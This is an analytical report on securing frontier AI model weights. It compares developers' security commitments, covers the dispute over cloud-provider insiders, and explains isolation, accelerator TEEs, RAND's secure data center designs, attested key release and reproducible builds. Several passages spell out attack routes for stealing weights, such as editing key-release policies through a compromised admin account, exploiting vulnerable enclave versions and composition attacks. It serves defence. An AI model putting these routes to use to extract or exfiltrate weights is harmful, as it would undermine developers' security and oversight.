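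Every developer could wait for the others to improve security first. The clause doesn't specify whether Google should match the best-protected comparable model or a typical one. If Anthropic is right that no frontier developer can stop the strongest attackers, Google could match its competitors' security on a model that calls for level 4 and still fall far short of that level. The loophole would be smaller if Google reached a threshold first, because there might then be no comparable model to match.

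Below these thresholds, version 3.1 adds "tracked capability levels" for models that could cause significant but not severe harm. Google DeepMind recommends no numbered security level for these tracked levels. If the company says a model has reached one, readers therefore can't infer from that which attackers the model's security should stop.

### Why OpenAI's measures can't be placed on the scale

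OpenAI's 2025 statement on its deployed models lists measures such as hardware-backed security. A company could build these measures to stop a petty thief or to resist a state, so they don't show where OpenAI's security falls on RAND's scale. The capability thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework don't show this either, because they concern what a model can do, not which attackers should be unable to steal it.

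Some of OpenAI's controls suggest where the attacker might be. On its research supercomputers, several people must approve access to stored weights, which makes it harder for a single dishonest employee to get them. The rule doesn't show whether OpenAI expects it to stop employees who work together, or a state that has recruited some of them.

The GPU proposal of May 2024 deals more directly with serving. Keeping weights encrypted until they reach the GPU would help against an attacker who had already compromised the host machine or the storage. That attacker could be an outside hacker, a cloud engineer who controls the host, or a data center technician with access to the disks. Anthropic's models also run in other companies' data centers, and the position of such engineers and technicians became the subject of a public dispute.

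### Whether cloud providers' staff count as insiders

In November 2025, a critic argued publicly that Anthropic was breaching its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 2.2, then in force, required Anthropic to be highly protected against most attackers who might try to steal the weights of its ASL-3 models. The list of attackers in scope included corporate espionage teams. The critic's argument went as follows:

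1. Anthropic serves Claude from data centers run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the weights are on machines that these companies control.
2. A senior executive at one of them could order a corporate espionage team to steal the weights. The team could alter access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a machine of its choice.
3. With unlimited physical access, a competent team could get the weights out of a serving machine, where they have to be decrypted.
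4. Anthropic was therefore not highly protected against a kind of attacker it had promised to stop.

The critic argued that Anthropic had promised more than it could deliver, and that this made its other promises harder to trust. The critic did not think it reckless of Anthropic to use the three companies' data centers, and put the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at roughly 6 percent.

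#### The replies

Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that ASL-3 protections apply everywhere the company deploys its models, including partners' clouds, and that it had made no exceptions. The officer declined to discuss particular partners and later answered the critic's concerns by pointing to the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders.

Another Anthropic employee also argued at first that the attack was out of scope, saying that "insider" could naturally include people at a partner company, as it does in guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The critic answered that nearly everyone outside Anthropic would take the word to mean Anthropic's own staff. The critic estimated that the exclusion would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people on the broad reading, instead of 50 to 100.

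The employee explained that "sophisticated insiders" was supposed to mean people authorized to access the weights, and doubted that partners had thousands of them. A technician who could reach the machine but was not authorized to access the weights would be in scope after all. The employee believed that Anthropic was highly protected against such technicians, but said this was a personal impression, not an official finding.

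This changed the defense considerably. Anthropic can keep its promise without being able to stop provider staff if they are excluded, but if most of them are in scope, it needs controls that work against people who run the building. An outside commenter argued that such controls exist. Amazon's Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its cloud servers, is designed so that no Amazon operator can read customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in it that would undermine this claim.

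The critic replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. A 2025 paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic sets out what confidential inference would require, and the critic took it as a sign that ordinary data centers lacked those measures. The paper at most suggests this, because it describes a design and doesn't establish what Anthropic's providers had installed. But Thiergart and colleagues observe that commercial threat models leave out physical attacks, which strengthens the critic's general concern. A review of operators' access through software doesn't establish what a team with physical access to the hardware could do.

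Others found the motive implausible, since the theft would probably be a felony and a cloud company would lose far more than it could gain. The critic pointed to Volkswagen's emissions fraud as a case of a large company taking a similar risk. The policy listed kinds of attackers and did not exclude those with little reason to attack, so a weak motive made the theft less likely but did not put the attacker out of scope.

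A later incident shows that people at partner companies can carry out attacks, though on a smaller scale. According to rud.is, contractors at data-labeling vendors exploited a flaw in April 2026 to get a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. They did not get any weights, and the attack did not require an order from an executive.

#### What the policy text supports

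The text of version 2.2 mostly supports the critic's view of the scope. It listed "internal employees" among the attackers and covered models in a partner's environment separately, requiring Anthropic to document how those models would meet the standard. Anthropic's explanation of the May 2025 change also refers to the small number of "employees" who might be able to steal a model. None of this suggests that a technician at Amazon counted as an insider.

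The definition of a sophisticated insider supports the opposite conclusion, but only if a provider's staff count as insiders. It refers to access to "systems that process model weights", and a technician who maintains a serving machine has such access. The employee's narrower reading, which required authorized access to the weights themselves, doesn't match that wording.

The exclusion of about ten powerful non-state groups is also a poor fit for corporate espionage teams at cloud providers. It concerned groups that can develop new zero-day attacks, and a company that owns the data center may not need one. These teams were therefore probably in scope. Whether Anthropic breached the policy depends on whether such a team could have extracted the weights, and neither side published a test of that.

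#### What version 3 changed

Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. Since then, its Risk Reports have described the attackers covered by ASL-3 as part of its current protections, and the policy commits Anthropic to maintaining or improving those protections. A critic making the same argument now would have to show that the description was inaccurate or that Anthropic had let its protections weaken, rather than that it had failed to meet a defined security standard.

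The February report keeps the wording at the center of the dispute, which includes corporate espionage and defines sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights. The report lists Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as places where customers can use Opus 4.6, but it doesn't settle whether a cloud provider's staff are insiders.

Version 3 names much stronger attackers for more capable models, but mainly in its recommendations for the whole industry. Once AI can automate AI research, a developer should be able to argue that stolen weights will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, even from groups backed by top-tier states. The recommendations also cover malicious insiders with the highest access, up to the chief executive. Anthropic suggests this would likely require security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, although RAND designed SL4 for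 states' standard operations and SL5 for their top-priority ones.

Anthropic's own plan at that threshold includes ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. In April 2026, it reported that it had launched them. The projects come from its Frontier Safety Roadmap. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, notes in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the roadmap's goals are not hard commitments.

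The industry recommendations also exempt companies bound by a credible, industry-wide safety regime from having to treat one another as threats to their weights. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all under such a regime, Anthropic could meet its own recommendation even if it couldn't keep these cloud hosts from accessing its weights.

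## Isolating the machines that hold the weights

The dispute over cloud providers' staff concerned one boundary, between a developer's weights and the company that owns the machine they run on. A weight-holding node also needs boundaries against the cloud's other customers and against the developer's own less secure systems. Publishers tend to call all of this "isolation", but each boundary stops different attacks:

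- *Tenant isolation* separates the node from other customers, or tenants, of the same cloud. Without it, an attacker could rent a machine from the provider and use a flaw in the shared equipment to reach the weights.
- *Host isolation* separates the running model from the rest of its machine. That includes the operating system, the hypervisor (software that divides a physical machine into several virtual ones) and the people who operate them. A TEE provides this kind of isolation.
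- *Network isolation* separates the node from the internet and from the developer's other networks, such as those for office laptops and test systems. An attacker who takes over a laptop then has a harder time getting to the weights.

A developer can have any of these without the others. A developer that doesn't share its data center has no other tenants to guard against, but its administrators may still be able to read a node's memory. A node with excellent host isolation can still leak weights if the program inside the TEE has a flaw and an open connection to the internet.

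| Publisher | Tenant isolation | Host isolation | Network isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2024 | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended, but not for every use |
| Anthropic, 2025 and 2026 | In use at partners, if "logical separation" means this | Not among its ten listed controls | In use |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic, June 2025 | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended for the protected program's connections |
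| Google and Google DeepMind, 2024 to 2026 | Conditional (2024) | In use for users' data; conditional for weights (2024) | Conditional (2024); recommended at level 4 (2026) |
| RAND (2024) | Recommended from SL3 | Recommended from SL4 | Recommended, strictest at SL5 |
| RAND, August 2026 | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Thiergart and colleagues, 2026 | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |

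### What the three developers describe

OpenAI's requirements for tenant isolation go further than the name suggests, because they also cover the cloud provider. In its May 2024 proposal, OpenAI set out three:

- An attacker with access to one tenant must not be able to compromise weights stored in another. The architecture should eliminate whole "classes of vulnerabilities" that would allow this, which is a higher standard than fixing known flaws.
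- Technical or operational weaknesses at the provider must not expose the developer's AI systems.
- Unauthorized cloud engineers and data center technicians must not be able to get at the weights. Neither must anyone who steals these employees' credentials or recruits them.

OpenAI wants protection against these engineers and technicians, the same people Anthropic's employees and its critic disagreed about. However, "unauthorized" doesn't cover a provider's engineer to whom the developer has granted access. The requirements count as recommendations rather than rules in force, despite the repeated "must", because OpenAI introduced all six measures as investments in "future capabilities".

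OpenAI called "airgap", the popular term for a network with no connection to any other, "underspecified" for AI services, which need connections to be useful. It preferred "flexible network isolation", in which AI systems can work offline, away from the internet and other untrusted networks. It wanted similar properties for the management networks that administrators use to reach these systems, because attackers can use the same route. OpenAI exempted uses such as internet-facing tools, so its proposal gives little guidance on how to isolate the machines behind ChatGPT.

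Anthropic says in one sentence of its February 2026 Risk Report that it uses network isolation between environments of different sensitivity levels to limit how far an attacker can move from a less sensitive system. The report does not name the environments or describe what enforces the boundaries between them, so the isolation could be anything from firewall rules to separate physical networks.

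Anthropic calls this measure segmentation. It is also a weak sign of ASL-3 security in particular, because the company's older ASL-2 standard, for less dangerous models, already called for "segmented system isolation". In its 2025 report on ASL-3, Anthropic summarized segmentation and some other measures only briefly because security professionals knew them well.

In the same report, Anthropic requires outside partners to provide "logical separation", which usually means that software or configuration separates systems that may share hardware. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the separation is from the partner's other customers, from the partner's own systems, or both. Customers may rarely share a server, because a frontier model can fill every accelerator in it, but they may still share storage and network equipment.

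Google's position differs because it owns a cloud and designs its own TPUs. When it serves Gemini from its data centers, host isolation protects the weights from Google's own staff, and the other tenants are Google's cloud customers. Google DeepMind's frameworks list isolating the weights only as a conditional or recommended measure. Google's Private AI Compute service already provides host isolation, in order to protect users' data. Hardware that hides a user's request from administrators may well hide the weights in the same memory, but the service covers only some consumer features and provides no assurance about other copies of Gemini.

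### RAND's requirements by security level

RAND's 2024 benchmarks deal with all three boundaries, though under other names. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Tenant isolation | Host isolation | Network isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Standard cloud is enough | No TEE required | Commercial network security, such as a firewall |
| SL2 | Standard cloud is enough | No TEE required | Weights only on servers; work network separate from guest network |
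| SL3 | No machines shared with other organizations; a cloud network reserved for sensitive data | No TEE required | No machines shared with less secure applications |
| SL4 | At least a separate room for the developer's hardware | Confidential computing when available, with protection against physical attacks | Physically separate setup, with specialized hardware at every external connection |
| SL5 | As SL4 | For live services, tamperproof devices that cannot output weights | For other uses, a completely isolated network |

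From SL3 up, RAND no longer accepts an ordinary public cloud. It gives Amazon's GovCloud, which serves US government work, as an example of a suitable network and rules out standard AWS. Anthropic offers its main commercial models through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure. If these providers keep the weights on their standard networks, the arrangement falls short of RAND's SL3 benchmark, though Anthropic doesn't claim to meet it.

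Anthropic uses more isolated clouds for its national security customers. It reported in February 2026 that Claude Gov, the version of Claude for these customers, ran in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Its users need at least a Secret clearance and must work from accredited networks. But the most capable Claude Gov model was based on Sonnet 4.5, while the stronger Opus 4.6 ran in the commercial clouds. Anthropic therefore seems to have chosen clouds based on how sensitive the customers' work was rather than how dangerous a stolen model would be.

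RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet its SL4 requirements, though a more specialized service might. At this level, every connection to the protected setup has to go through specialized hardware that cannot run arbitrary programs and accepts only simple requests, such as requests for inference. This prevents an attacker from installing software on the gateway and using it as a base, as they could with an ordinary server. RAND also wanted developers to disable any means of communication the machines didn't need, for instance by removing Wi-Fi modules and filling USB ports with epoxy.

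RAND allows the protected setup to be a single server or a whole data center, so a claim about SL4 could refer to either. If the boundary is around the whole data center, the rules on external connections don't apply to traffic between machines inside it, so an attacker who compromises one machine may find it easy to reach the rest.

For SL5, RAND offered two ways to store weights. Training and much of the research would take place on a completely isolated network. Live services, including public ones, would use a new device modeled on a hardware security module. The device would keep the weights inside a TEE that allowed inference and limited fine-tuning but had no function for outputting them. RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and left basic questions open, such as how a developer would copy weights to more devices when demand rose.

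RAND has also published a more general list of security controls for AI systems, in which it recommends segmenting the systems that process weights and isolating weight storage from outside access. Anthropic's one-sentence description would satisfy the item on segmentation, but readers can learn almost nothing from it about whether Anthropic meets the SL4 benchmark.

### Bringing the accelerator inside the protected boundary

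For AI, host isolation has to cover the accelerator as well as the main processor (CPU). Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that an attacker might read the weights on their way between the chips, or might get around the protection by using the accelerator's diagnostic features, such as memory dumps and performance counters. Their paper describes two approaches, each with two variants.

#### Native support in the accelerator

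Some accelerators can form a TEE of their own. The chip receives encrypted weights, decrypts them in its private memory and encrypts the results before they leave. It also switches off its diagnostic features during the computation and produces its own attestation. The paper gives NVIDIA's H100 as an example. The variants differ in what the CPU can see:

- With end-to-end transfer, only the accelerator can use the decryption key. Programs on the CPU forward encrypted data like a "router", so they don't need a TEE, and an attacker who controls them sees only encrypted weights.
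- With host-to-accelerator transfer, the CPU decrypts the weights in its own TEE, encrypts them again for the accelerator and passes them across, for example through an encrypted area of shared memory. This requires two TEEs, and a serious flaw in either could expose the weights.

End-to-end transfer therefore protects better against a compromised host. It also requires more of the chip, which has to obtain or generate the key without relying on the CPU to handle the weights.

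#### Attaching the accelerator to a TEE on the CPU

If the accelerator has no such support, or the developer doesn't use it, the developer can treat the chip as an extension of the CPU's TEE. Again there are two variants:

- With hardware-enforced access, the CPU or hypervisor lets only the TEE communicate with the accelerator. It might reserve certain processor cores for this purpose. It might also set up one-way memory areas, so that the TEE can write inputs that only the accelerator can read, and the accelerator can write outputs that only the TEE can read.
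- With a whole virtual machine as the TEE, the accelerator is inside the boundary by definition and needs no special handling. The operating system and all its services are inside too, which gives an attacker more to work with.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight". The weights reach the accelerator unencrypted, which may allow certain side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from physical or timing signals. The two companies add that a secure system would still need memory encryption, internal isolation and disabled diagnostic features on the accelerator. The approach is most needed on chips without native support, but it is also weakest there because those chips may lack some of these protections.

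#### What current chips allow

A developer's approach depends partly on which chips it has. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter article written after November 2025, elsiejang1 reports that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing on the accelerator itself. This need not contradict Google's account of Private AI Compute, since a host can attest its own software and attach a TPU to its TEE. Anthropic serves Claude partly on TPUs, so the copies running on them would lack native protection. elsiejang1 concludes more generally that the weakest chip or data center a developer uses determines how safe its weights are.

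Large models also run on many accelerators at once, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the links between these accelerators out of scope. The links mostly carry intermediate results during inference, but a developer may use them to distribute weights when a model starts up. Thiergart and colleagues require encryption on all links between accelerators that handle protected weights.

Even with a sound TEE, the cloud provider's administrators can normally use a separate set of controls to shut down a virtual machine, duplicate it or change its security policies. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that providers restrict access to these controls and avoid installing their own management programs inside customers' machines, but note that outsiders have difficulty checking such restrictions. Amazon's service terms for its Nitro System include a guarantee against operator access, so customers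 have a contractual promise as well as a technical one.

### RAND's secure inference data center

The approaches described so far add protection to a general-purpose server. In *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, RAND instead designs the whole facility around serving a model and leaves out anything that job doesn't need. The design aims to protect the weights, the algorithms and the users' data at SL5. It has four main elements.

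The first is *partitioned realms*. A realm is a part of the system with its own job and boundary, and data can pass between realms only at controlled points. For example, a designer might put the equipment that receives requests in one realm and the accelerators, which hold the weights, in another. An attacker who took over the receiving equipment would still be outside the realm with the weights.

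A *one-way data diode* is a hardware device that lets data through in only one direction. A common type sends light along an optical fiber from a transmitter to a receiver. The receiving end has no transmitter, so no software change can make it send data back. A firewall can also block return traffic, but an attacker who gains control of the firewall can change its rules.

How much a diode protects depends on where the users are. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) describes a terminal that runs a model locally and receives outside data through a one-way channel, with no return path to any external network. This works because the user sits at the terminal. A data center with remote users has to send answers out, so it also needs an outgoing path. A diode on that path would keep an attacker from sending commands in through it, but stolen weights could leave through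 it as easily as answers. The facility therefore also needs strict control over what each path accepts.

*Formally verified protocols* between realms can supply that control. A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages, and formal verification means proving mathematically that the rules always have a certain property. An engineer might prove, for instance, that no sequence of incoming requests can make the accelerator realm send a message in an unapproved format. Testing can try only some sequences, whereas a proof covers all of them if the engineers have stated the right property and the equipment behaves as they assumed. Stolen data could still be hidden in ordinary-looking answers that follow an approved format, so limits on volume are still needed.

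RAND applies formal methods to the components that need the highest assurance and describes its method as running from "concept to circuit". Proofs become much harder as systems grow, which is one reason for RAND to insist on minimal features.

*Fixed software* keeps the facility in the state that its designers checked. It gives attackers fewer chances to insert malicious code through an update, a method that has worked against many well-defended organizations. But the operator also can't quickly patch a newly discovered flaw.

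#### What the facility gives up

The limits on connectivity, software and physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. An earlier slide deck by a RAND researcher and a co-author, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), shows what such limits could involve. To protect an AI data center from state attackers, Comer and Young listed the steps it had to perform, removed every unnecessary step and feature, and worked out the constraints on what remained. The slides do not mention RAND's August design, but their design choices are very similar. The table adds the likely benefits and drawbacks of each choice.

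| Choice by Comer and Young | Likely benefit | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Service that tolerates delays and interruptions | Operators can disconnect the facility when they suspect an attack | Users can't count on an immediate answer |
| Fixed software and no networking | Attackers have few remote ways in | New models and fixes arrive slowly |
| Custom, special-purpose design | Fewer features to attack | Less use of standard equipment |
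| Restricted physical inputs | Altered parts are harder to smuggle in | Repairs and expansion take longer |
| Minimal staff on site | Fewer people to bribe or threaten | Faults may last longer |

Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside". They based this judgment on one design exercise and gave no measurements to support it. It still poses a problem for commercial developers, whose published controls are mostly the kind that companies add to general-purpose systems.

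With these limits, a public chatbot would be slow, often out of date and sometimes unavailable. RAND instead recommends uses that include national security and emergency response. National security fits easily, because governments face the strongest attackers and can restrict who uses a model. Emergency response is more surprising if the final design still tolerates delays, as the version in the slides did. RAND may have included it because responders need to trust that nobody has tampered with the model, and the design aims to protect the model's integrity as well as its secrecy.

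RAND's claim that the facility can be built today conflicts with its 2024 report, in which it stated that achieving SL5 was not possible and would likely require help from the national security community. RAND also judged then that off-the-shelf solutions and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. The new design gives up most connectivity and relies on purpose-built features, which may explain part of the change. It is still a proposal, and RAND asks others to begin detailed design and prototyping. RAND describes the technologies as proven, but proven technologies can fail in new ways when combined.

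### Weight Enclaves in the SL5 Standard

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* takes the term SL5 from RAND but comes from a separate group with a different purpose. Thiergart and colleagues want frontier developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. They mainly consider a company close to fully automating its AI research. Such a company has to train, modify and study its models, so it can't freeze its software as RAND's facility does.

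Their design has two layers. The outer layer, the SL5 Network, has no connection to external networks and no publicly accessible parts. Inside it are Weight Enclaves, which contain the protected weights and the systems that need direct access to them for work such as training, inference, fine-tuning and research into a model's internal workings. A researcher in the outer layer can therefore use a model without having access to its weights. AI models carry out experiments in confined areas outside the enclaves.

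Each enclave has to be in a single building. A company can have several, but it can't connect them directly by network, and it has to use encrypted physical media for any transfer above the enclave's outgoing data limit. This is a serious burden for developers that train one model across several data centers. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative workaround, that each site could train separately and exchange updates once a day on physical media. They accept that distributed training might be infeasible under their rules.

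Inside an enclave, they want host isolation that the accelerator controls. The accelerator has to cut off the host's access to its memory before it decrypts anything, and finish encrypting the results before it restores access. An administrator with full control of the host cannot override this. This requirement is close to end-to-end transfer in the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips don't meet this requirement.

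New code can enter an enclave after testing and signing, which creates a risk that RAND's fixed software reduces. A compromised host could run small, individually approved operations in an order that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and suggest two possible defenses. In one, the accelerator checks that operations run in an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't rely on the CPU for security. In the other, developers merge several operations into a single program that the host can't rearrange, and verify that the program leaks nothing. They don't yet know whether either would work for ordinary training and inference.

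The draft does not settle whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. Its contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer and a deputy to Anthropic's, but the group states that their inclusion does not necessarily mean they endorse everything in it. The draft is not evidence that either company is building Weight Enclaves.

RAND's facility is easier to secure because it serves a finished model to a limited group of users, whereas Weight Enclaves have to protect a model that researchers are still changing. But RAND's design doesn't protect the copies of the weights used in training and research, which are the main focus of the SL5 Standard.

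### Signs that isolation is weaker than it sounds

How well a TEE protects a model depends partly on what else runs inside it. In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the protected program does little more than load and run the model, and it communicates through one predefined channel. But a provider can also truthfully say that a model runs in a TEE when the TEE is an entire virtual machine, which may contain a remote login service, monitoring tools and dozens of other programs. An attacker who exploits a flaw in one of those programs is already inside the TEE, which then no longer protects the model.

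Descriptions of confidential computing that don't mention the accelerator are similarly suspect, because the protection may stop at the CPU or the weights may cross to the accelerator unencrypted. Readers can tell which variant a developer uses if the description names the chip and the method of transfer.

A network described as "air-gapped" can also extend beyond one building. Thiergart and colleagues apply the term to the SL5 Network, which is cut off from outside networks but may link offices and data centers in different cities. They require at least two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. They still list as an open question whether long-distance links can withstand attacks by states.

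Some isolation claims cover only the network that carries users' requests. Administrators typically reach the same machines through a management network, and OpenAI wanted similar isolation for that network too. If a company describes strict isolation for its main network but doesn't mention the management network, readers can't assume that both are isolated as strictly.

Exceptions can weaken a well-designed network boundary, because an attacker may need only one permitted connection between two networks to cross it. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its continuing work, though it did not link these exceptions to segmentation in particular.

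Testing can find such connections. At SL4, RAND calls for software inside the protected setup that continually tries to copy itself and contact an internet server, and for a team that searches by hand for ways to get data out. Results from such tests on the machines that serve customers would be much stronger evidence of isolation than a diagram of separate networks.

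## Releasing decryption keys only to verified machines

Isolation protects the weights on a serving machine, but developers also keep copies in storage, which more people and programs can usually reach. If a developer encrypts those copies, a thief also needs the key, which is far easier to smuggle out than the weights. RAND's SL2 benchmark calls for at least 256-bit encryption, and a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, so it would fit in one short reply to a user. Attested key release keeps the key away from people and ordinary servers by giving it only to an approved program inside a TEE.

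### How a node gets the key

The reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic commonly uses *envelope encryption*, in which a *data key* encrypts the weights and a *wrapping key* inside the KMS encrypts the data key. The developer can keep the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key in ordinary cloud storage, because a thief can't read either without the wrapping key.

With two keys, the KMS decrypts a few dozen bytes instead of terabytes. The developer can also replace the wrapping key without re-encrypting the weights. But replacing the wrapping key doesn't help if someone has already stolen the data key, which still decrypts every copy of the weights encrypted with it.

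A node obtains the data key in seven steps:

1. Programs on the host machine start the TEE and copy the encrypted weights into it. In this design, the cloud provider runs these programs, and the TEE can communicate with the outside world only through them.
2. The program inside the TEE creates a one-time pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which stays in the TEE, can decrypt it.
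3. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the hashes of the running software and the one-time public key.
4. The program opens an encrypted connection to the KMS and sends it the attestation and the encrypted data key.
5. The KMS checks the signature and compares the hashes with those its policy allows. If they don't match, it refuses the request.
6. The KMS decrypts the data key with the wrapping key, encrypts it again with the one-time public key, and sends it back.
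7. The program recovers the data key with its private key, decrypts the weights and loads the model.

An intruder who controls the host can see these messages but can't use them. The one-time public key is part of the signed attestation, so signature verification fails if the intruder substitutes a different key. Resending an old attestation doesn't work either, because the KMS would encrypt its reply for a private key that the intruder doesn't have.

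Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the program in the TEE to be a generic loader that contains none of the developer's secrets, since anyone with a copy could find them by reverse engineering. Outsiders can then audit the program without seeing the model. The same loader can run many models, so the list of approved hashes changes less often.

The exchange can still fail if the developer sets it up badly. Some TEEs have a debug mode in which an outsider can watch the program run. If the KMS releases the key to a TEE in that mode, an attacker can probably read the weights as soon as the program decrypts them.

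Attackers can also exploit old software that the KMS policy still accepts. Suppose engineers find a flaw in version 12 of the loader and replace it with version 13, but forget to remove version 12 from the policy. An attacker can start version 12, pass the check and exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. Removing version 12 from the policy prevents this attack, but a node that already has the data key keeps it until someone shuts the node down. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues ask developers to keep verifying attestations while the machines run and to record the results in tamper-evident logs.

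### Where to put the KMS

A developer can use the cloud provider's KMS, run a KMS on a machine it controls, or run one inside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss the risks of each. The table shows who could still obtain the data key.

| Location of the KMS | Who could still obtain the data key | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's KMS, in the developer's account | The provider, anyone who can edit the policy, and anyone who takes over such a person's account | The developer has to trust the provider and its own cloud account |
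| Machine controlled by the developer | The machine's administrators, and an intruder who takes it over or gets past its attestation check | The developer has to build a secure KMS and protect its connection to the nodes |
| Inside the TEE | Someone who breaks the TEE or gets a leaky program approved | The developer has to store keys reliably inside the TEE |

The cloud provider's key management service (KMS) is the most convenient option for holding the decryption keys because it may already be able to check attestations from the provider's trusted execution environments (TEEs). But the provider has physical and network access to the KMS and could bypass its key-release policy. This weakens the case for using a TEE to protect weights from the provider.

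#### How an administrator's account defeats the check

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a developer that uses Amazon's cloud and loses control of an administrator account. The attack would go as follows:

1. The attacker logs in as the administrator and finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket.
2. The attacker finds out which key in Amazon's KMS protects them. The policy allows decryption only for the approved program in a TEE, so a direct request fails.
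3. The attacker edits the policy to allow requests from an account they control.
4. The attacker asks the KMS to decrypt, and it now does so without requiring an attestation.
5. The attacker decrypts the weights on an ordinary machine.

This attack bypasses the TEE without compromising it. So a developer's claim that only attested machines can decrypt its weights depends on who can change the policy. The developer can make this attack harder by letting very few people change the policy and ensuring that those people can't access the stored weights.

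Running the KMS on the developer's own machine prevents this attack, because someone who controls the cloud account can no longer change the policy. But the machine has its own administrators, and someone who takes over one of their accounts may be able to change the policy, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic overstate the benefit when they write that this setup "eliminates the risk of policy edits". The developer also has to write the code that checks attestations, and a mistake in it could let a malicious program pass.

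Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging each use of the KMS to decrypt weights, wherever it runs. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the KMS offline and connecting it only when a node needs the key. This would suit a model with few users better than a public service that often starts new nodes to meet demand.

A developer can also have another company release the keys. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists what each party may hold in a reference design for serving proprietary models. The operator of the physical machines must not have model keys, unencrypted weights or the contents of decrypted memory. The supplier of the confidential computing software must not have production keys either, unless it explicitly runs a trusted key-release service. Even if the supplier has no keys, the developer has to trust it to enforce the release rules correctly.

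### Why SL4 and SL5 point to a KMS inside the TEE

At SL4, RAND calls for the key that encrypts the weights to be generated inside the TEE and stored nowhere else. A KMS outside the TEE can't meet this condition because it handles that key whenever it decrypts the key for a node. RAND doesn't specify where to put the KMS, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude from this condition that SL4 and SL5 effectively require one inside the TEE.

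With this arrangement, no administrator can obtain the key by logging in to a separate server or editing a cloud policy. But it is hard to build, partly because some TEEs have no lasting storage and cannot regenerate the same secret random numbers, so they lose everything when they restart. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest leaving one TEE running permanently and keeping the keys in its encrypted memory. If that TEE lost power, the keys would be gone unless another TEE also had them.

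At SL5, RAND rules out keeping a backup of the key outside the TEE, even for such an emergency. Its "irrecoverable key policy" allows no alternative way to retrieve a key, even if losing it makes the data permanently unreadable. RAND is concerned that staff with emergency access can become a way around every other protection. Some of the experts it interviewed described systems with several layers of encryption in which certain employees in operations or legal departments could still get all the keys.

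A large service also has many nodes. If each node had its own key, the developer would have to encrypt a separate copy of the weights for each one. If the nodes shared a key, it would have to be sent from one TEE to another. Each TEE could attest itself to the next, but the key would no longer stay inside a single TEE, and it is unclear from RAND's wording whether that is acceptable.

A developer that builds its own KMS also has to update it when attestations change. In October 2025, Google Cloud's *Release notes* warned that a firmware update had changed the format of attestations from AMD processors, and that software written for the old format might stop working. A KMS that couldn't read the new format might refuse keys to legitimate nodes, and a public service could then have trouble starting new ones.

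Finally, the weights are unencrypted until the developer encrypts them for serving. If training takes place outside a TEE, an attacker can steal them there without needing a key from the KMS. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest securing the training machines as well as possible and destroying the unencrypted weights right after encryption. A more ambitious alternative is to train inside a TEE, so that even the developer's staff never have direct access to the weights.

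### Checking the program that receives the key

A program that leaks data still gets the decryption key if its hash is approved, so someone has to determine what the program does before approving it. RAND's SL4 benchmark requires the code to be audited and signed in advance, and to output nothing except the model's response.

This requirement is hard to meet because programs that run AI models usually depend on a lot of other software. RAND thought popular machine learning platforms would probably fail a strict security review for this reason, and that a developer would need to either put great effort into securing one or build its own. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting with an empty software image and adding only the libraries the program needs.

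The developer could let others audit the source code by sharing it with the cloud provider or publishing it. Customers can check the code themselves only if the developer publishes it.

#### Reproducible builds

Auditors normally read source code, but the attestation contains a hash of the compiled program. Someone who controls the machine that compiles the code can add malicious instructions after the audit. The KMS would then approve the malicious version, because its hash is the one the developer put on the list.

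A *reproducible build* guards against this by always producing exactly the same program from the same source code. It works as follows:

1. The developer gives the other parties the source code and build instructions, including the exact versions of the tools.
2. One party builds the program and publishes the result.
3. The others build it independently and compare their results with the published program.
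4. If all the results are identical, the developer can put the program's hash in the KMS policy. If they differ, someone has to find out why.

This requires every stage of the build to be reproducible. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three typical stages: compiling the code, putting it in a container with its supporting software, and packaging the container for the TEE. Even a date recorded in one of the files could change the hash. The build tool Bazel can produce reproducible images for Google's Confidential Space, a service for running programs in TEEs.

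If a developer can't make its build reproducible, analysts can use specialized tools to compare the finished program with the source code. Alternatively, the developer can use a program that a third party has built and checked. Both options require more trust than a reproducible build would, either in the analysts' thoroughness or in the third party.

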